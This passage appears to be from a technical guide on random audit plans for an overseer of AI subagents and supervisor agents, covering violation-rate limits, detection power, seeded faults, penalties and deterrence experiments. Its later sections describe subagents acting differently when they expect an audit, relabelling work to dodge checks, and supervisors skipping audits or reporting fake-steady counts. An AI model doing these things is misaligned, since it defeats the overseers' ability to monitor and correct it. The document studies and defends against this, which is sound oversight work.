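For 133 audits, the limit is 3/133, or 2.3%. If the audits have a detection power of 0.8, the overseer should divide by 0.8 to account for missed violations, which raises the limit to 2.8%, or 28 violations a day. One clean day therefore cannot rule out the 2.5% violation rate that the running example reaches without commitment. A clean week lowers the limit to 0.4%, and a clean month lowers it to 0.1%.

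Small tests are much weaker. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) measures the damage that AI agents do in repeated runs of office tasks. Many tasks had no damage in eight runs, but the 95% confidence interval for each of those tasks' damage rates still reaches 37%. Another task had damage in 4 of 32 runs. At that rate, eight runs would show no damage about a third of the time.

"Clean" here means that the overseer confirmed no violations, since 133 audits of sound work would normally produce several false reports.

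The overseer can re-check each report or correct the total. If r is the share of audits that report a violation, then r = dv + f(1 − v), which gives

v = (r − f) / (d − f).

This correction was first published in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when one language model grades another's answers. In the earlier example, where 100 audits produced almost nine reports, the correction recovers the true violation rate of 5%.

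The correction removes bias from the estimated violation rate, but the estimate is still noisy. Suppose 5% of a week's 931 audits report a violation, which is exactly the false-alarm rate. The corrected estimate is then zero, with an upper limit of about 1.6%. If the overseer re-checked the roughly 47 reports and found them all false, the limit would fall to 0.4%.

### Combining results from different audit rates

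When audit rates differ between tasks, the overseer should weight each confirmed violation by one divided by the task's audit rate. Suppose it audits half of 100 risky tasks and a tenth of the other 900, and confirms five violations in the first group and two in the second. The raw violation rate is 7 out of 140 audited tasks, or 5%. But the weighted counts are about ten violations in the first group and 20 in the second, so the weighted rate is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. If audits detect 80% of violations, dividing by this detection power gives 3.75%.

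A violation found at an audit rate of 0.5% would count as 200, so a very low rate makes the estimate erratic. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, therefore set a minimum audit rate. They also reduce the noise by starting from a prediction for every task, which could come from a monitor. If m is the predicted probability of a violation, each task contributes m, and each audited task also contributes

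(y − m)/q,

where y is 1 if the audit finds a violation and 0 if not. The average over all tasks is correct on average even if the predictions are poor, provided the audits are accurate and the overseer knows every audit rate.

Auditing uncertain cases more often, in proportion to √(m(1 − m)), gives the most precise estimate. But in simulations by Ameur and colleagues, auditing everything at the same rate increased the variance by only about 8%. Deterrence and catching violations are usually better reasons than precision for using unequal rates. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), based on work with the US Internal Revenue Service, combines audits chosen to raise revenue with an unbiased estimate of noncompliance. Its method raised about as much revenue as the alternatives, but its estimates were noisier.

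Checking the results too often can also mislead. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 series of 3,000 tasks and recalculated a standard 95% confidence interval after every task. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the series. A method designed for continuous monitoring raised this to 99.5%, but its intervals were wider. Its guarantee applies only when the agent stays the same and the tasks are drawn independently, so the overseer should start a new estimate after each model update.

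Related tasks contain less information than the same number of independent ones. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues compared eight equally good systems on 40 software repositories with ten tasks each. Treating the tasks as independent produced a false difference between systems 18.8% of the time. Treating each repository as a unit reduced this to 3.5%. An overseer should group tasks from the same project.

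### Measuring detection power and false alarms

Seeded faults motivate the supervisors and also let the overseer measure their detection power. If the supervisors find 56 of 70 seeded faults, their estimated detection power is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 88%. If the true figure were 69%, the deterrence threshold would be 15.5% instead of 13.2%, so the overseer should account for the lower end of the interval when setting the audit rate.

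An average detection rate can hide a class of faults that auditors never find, so the overseer should estimate detection power separately for each important class. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) simulates an internal audit team that relies on a second agent and the provider's logs. The team reported 5.9% of the faults in two classes and none in two others. Its average was 3.0%, but it would never catch an adversary that could choose the class. In the same simulation, a single reviewer's catch rate rose from about 10% when the reviewer was least independent to 51% when the reviewer came from a different vendor.

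To estimate the false-alarm rate, the overseer can submit work it knows is sound, such as tasks that several experts have already checked. If auditors wrongly flag five of 100 such tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 2% to 11%. These tasks should be as long and complex as the real ones. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of three AI judges that recognized 84% to 88% of successful web tasks in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, but the false-alarm rate on short tasks would poorly predict the rate on long ones.

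### Testing deterrence with different audit rates

A low violation rate does not prove that audits deter violations, since the subagents might comply without them. To test this, the overseer can randomly assign groups of subagents to audit rates of 10% and 20%, one below the deterrence threshold and one above it, and tell each group its true rate. The test should use work where violations do little harm, because the group with the lower rate may violate on every task.

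The overseer should measure each group's violation rate with an independent check. People or an unrelated model could review the same number of randomly chosen tasks from each group, without imposing penalties. Comparing the number of violations reported by the regular auditors would be misleading, because the group audited more often would have more reports even if both groups behaved alike. If the true violation rates were 5% and 1%, and the check caught 80% of violations, the overseer would need to review about 350 tasks per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

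The inspection experiment in Gujarat used a similar design. According to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, the plants chosen for extra inspections were guaranteed one in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter. However, Duflo and colleagues estimated in their working paper that the average inspection in this group cost a plant only about half as much as one in the comparison group. An overseer should keep penalties the same in both groups while varying the audit rate.

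Comparing treated and untreated groups can mislead if the groups communicate. In *Firm Networks and Tax Compliance* (Almunia, Henning and colleagues, 2025), Uganda's tax authority wrote to firms about mismatches between sellers' reported sales and buyers' reported purchases. When only the buyer received a letter, the share of mismatches that sellers corrected rose by 7.9 percentage points, and the share that buyers corrected rose by 2.9 points. Counting those sellers as an untreated comparison group would have underestimated the letters' effect.

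They avoided this by choosing 1,235 pairs of trading partners with no direct trading links between different pairs, and randomizing whole pairs. An overseer could similarly assign audit rates to whole groups of subagents that share no messages, files or memory with other groups. Changing the rate for only one member of a connected team would tell the overseer little.

Shared weights cause the same problem even without communication. If penalties from the 20% group train the model that both groups use, the 10% group will improve too, and the audits will seem to have no effect. To test whether subagents respond to the threat of an audit, the overseer should keep the weights fixed during the experiment. To test whether training on the penalties changes their behavior, it should train two copies from the same starting point at different audit rates and compare them. It should also vary the tasks,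 because 50 copies responding to the same instructions provide much less evidence than 50 independent agents.

### Signs of trouble and how to respond

Violations may cluster just outside the categories that auditors check. *Distortion by Audit*, a study of public purchasing in Chile, found that auditors made more than twice as many checks on competitive auctions as on comparable direct contracts, and that audits led purchasing officials to use fewer auctions. In Uganda, sellers who received letters reported $512 more in monthly sales to registered firms but $309 less in sales to final customers, which the authority could not cross-check. Their monthly tax bill rose by only $13. An overseer that sees a sudden increase in work labeled "routine" should include that category in the random draw and audit a sample of the labels.

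Subagents may also behave differently when an audit is likely. If an independent check finds more violations on unaudited tasks than on audited ones, the subagents probably have some clue about which tasks will be audited. By the formula in *Blindfold*, an advantage of 0.05 in telling the two apart could hide a violation rate of 4.3% at an audit rate of 13.3%, even though 133 clean audits seem to rule out any rate above 2.8%. In that case, the overseer should disregard the violation rate estimated from the audits and choose which tasks to audit only after the subagents hand in their work.

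Some supervisors report the same number of violations every day. A careful supervisor that does 27 audits a day, with planted faults in 5% of them, would report about 2.4 violations a day on average. The chance that it would report the same number five days in a row is about one in 400. If a supervisor's count never changes, the overseer should plant more faults in its audits and repeat some of those audits.

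A backlog of unreviewed reports weakens deterrence. If nobody reviews a fifth of the reports, only four-fifths of the planned penalties take effect, and the deterrence threshold rises from 13.2% to 16.6%. The overseer should cut back on targeted audits until it has cleared the backlog, and count a task as audited only once somebody has resolved its report.

### A complete audit plan

The following plan for the running example fits within 30 units of the overseer's own time a day, assuming that every audit, seeded fault and re-check takes one unit of time, whoever does it. The table leaves out the separate checks on actions that could do permanent damage.

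| Part of the plan | Daily number or value |
|---|---|
| Random audits by supervisor agents | 170 |
| Random skip-level audits by the overseer | 10 |
| Random floor: chance of an audit for any task | 18% |
| Targeted audits by supervisors of flagged or influential work | 30 |
| Seeded faults, in 5% of the supervisors' audits | 10 |
| Re-checks of reported violations | About 10 |
| Penalty to a subagent for a confirmed violation | 9 |
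| Penalty to a subagent for an admitted violation | 0.3 |
| Penalty to a supervisor for a missed seeded fault | 40 |
| Penalty to a supervisor for a false report | 2 |
| Total daily cost | 230 |

After a subagent hands in a task, a program makes one random draw. It sends the task to a supervisor from another team with 17% probability, to the overseer with 1% probability, and otherwise to nobody. The overseer penalizes a subagent only after re-checking the report. If those re-checks are always right, honest subagents are never penalized, and the deterrence threshold falls from 13.2% to 12.5%.

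At the 18% floor, a subagent loses 0.44 on average by committing a violation. A subagent that has already broken a rule therefore does better to admit it, give up the gain and accept a penalty of 0.3. The plan still deters violations if detection power falls to 0.56, or if supervisors skip almost a third of their random audits. The penalties for supervisors exceed the minimums of about 27 and 1.4 calculated earlier.

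In a week, the plan produces about 1,260 random audits and 70 seeded faults. If the overseer confirms no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 0.3%, or three violations a day. The overseer also uses these weekly results to decide when to change the plan.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| One confirmed violation | Search the work of the other copies for the same fault, but keep the rate |
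| Five or more confirmed violations in random audits | Raise the floor to 25% and investigate the cause |
| Auditors find fewer than 46 of the 70 seeded faults | Raise the floor in proportion to the fall in detection power |
| One supervisor finds fewer than 7 of its 14 seeded faults | Move its audits to others and test it further |
| Fewer than 1,160 random audits completed | Restore the missing capacity before doing any targeted audits |
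| Eight weeks with no confirmed violations, detection power near 0.8, and no more violations in a test group at 15% | Announce a floor of 15%, then introduce it |

Five confirmed violations in a week imply about 35 in total. The limit of 46 seeded faults found gives the overseer time to act, because deterrence fails only when auditors find fewer than about 39. Even if all five supervisors were careful, one would fall below its own limit by chance about once every 80 weeks, so the overseer responds with more testing instead of immediate replacement.

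The clean weeks alone do not justify a lower floor, since the audits may have caused them. But after eight weeks, 560 seeded faults would narrow the interval for detection power to about 77% to 83%. Even at 77%, the threshold is 13%, which leaves some margin below 15%.

### If detection power is halved

Suppose a new kind of task halves the detection power to 0.4 and everything else stays the same. The deterrence threshold doubles to 25%, so at the 18% floor a subagent gains 0.28 on average from each violation. Supervisors also gain by skipping audits, because each skipped audit saves 1 in effort and adds only 0.8 in expected penalties for missed faults. If every subagent violated on every task and the supervisors stopped auditing, the overseer would lose almost 50,000 a day.

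Seeded faults would reveal the change quickly if they included the new kind of task, because auditors would find about eight of 20 seeded faults over two days instead of 16. The overseer would have to double the random floor to restore the original margin.

| | Detection power 0.8 | Detection power 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence threshold | 12.5% | 25% |
| Random floor | 18% | 36% |
| Random audits by supervisors | 170 | 350 |
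| Seeded faults | 10 | 19 |
| Re-checks of reports | About 10 | About 19 |
| Penalty to a supervisor for a missed fault | 40 | 80 |
| Penalty to a supervisor for a false report | 2 | 5 |
| Overseer's own time | 30 | 48 |
| Total daily cost | 230 | 428 |

The re-checks matter more in this case because the alternative, the correction formula, is more sensitive to error. Its denominator, d − f, falls from 0.75 to 0.35, which more than doubles the effect of errors in the reported rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this denominator is small.

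An overseer that still had only 30 units of time could run the new plan for three of the five teams. It should then give the other two teams only work where a violation would do little harm, or stop using them. Alternatively, it could keep the 18% floor for all five teams and raise the subagents' penalty from 9 to 19, which in theory deters violations equally well. But the supervisors would still need stronger incentives, and a week in which the audits found no violations would rule out only violation rates above 0.6%, compared with 0.3% under the new plan.

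More thorough audits may be the best solution. If they restored the detection power to 0.8, the overseer could return to the original 210 audits a day. Each audit could then use up to 94% more resources, and the total would still be less than for the 428 audits a day that the doubled floor would require.
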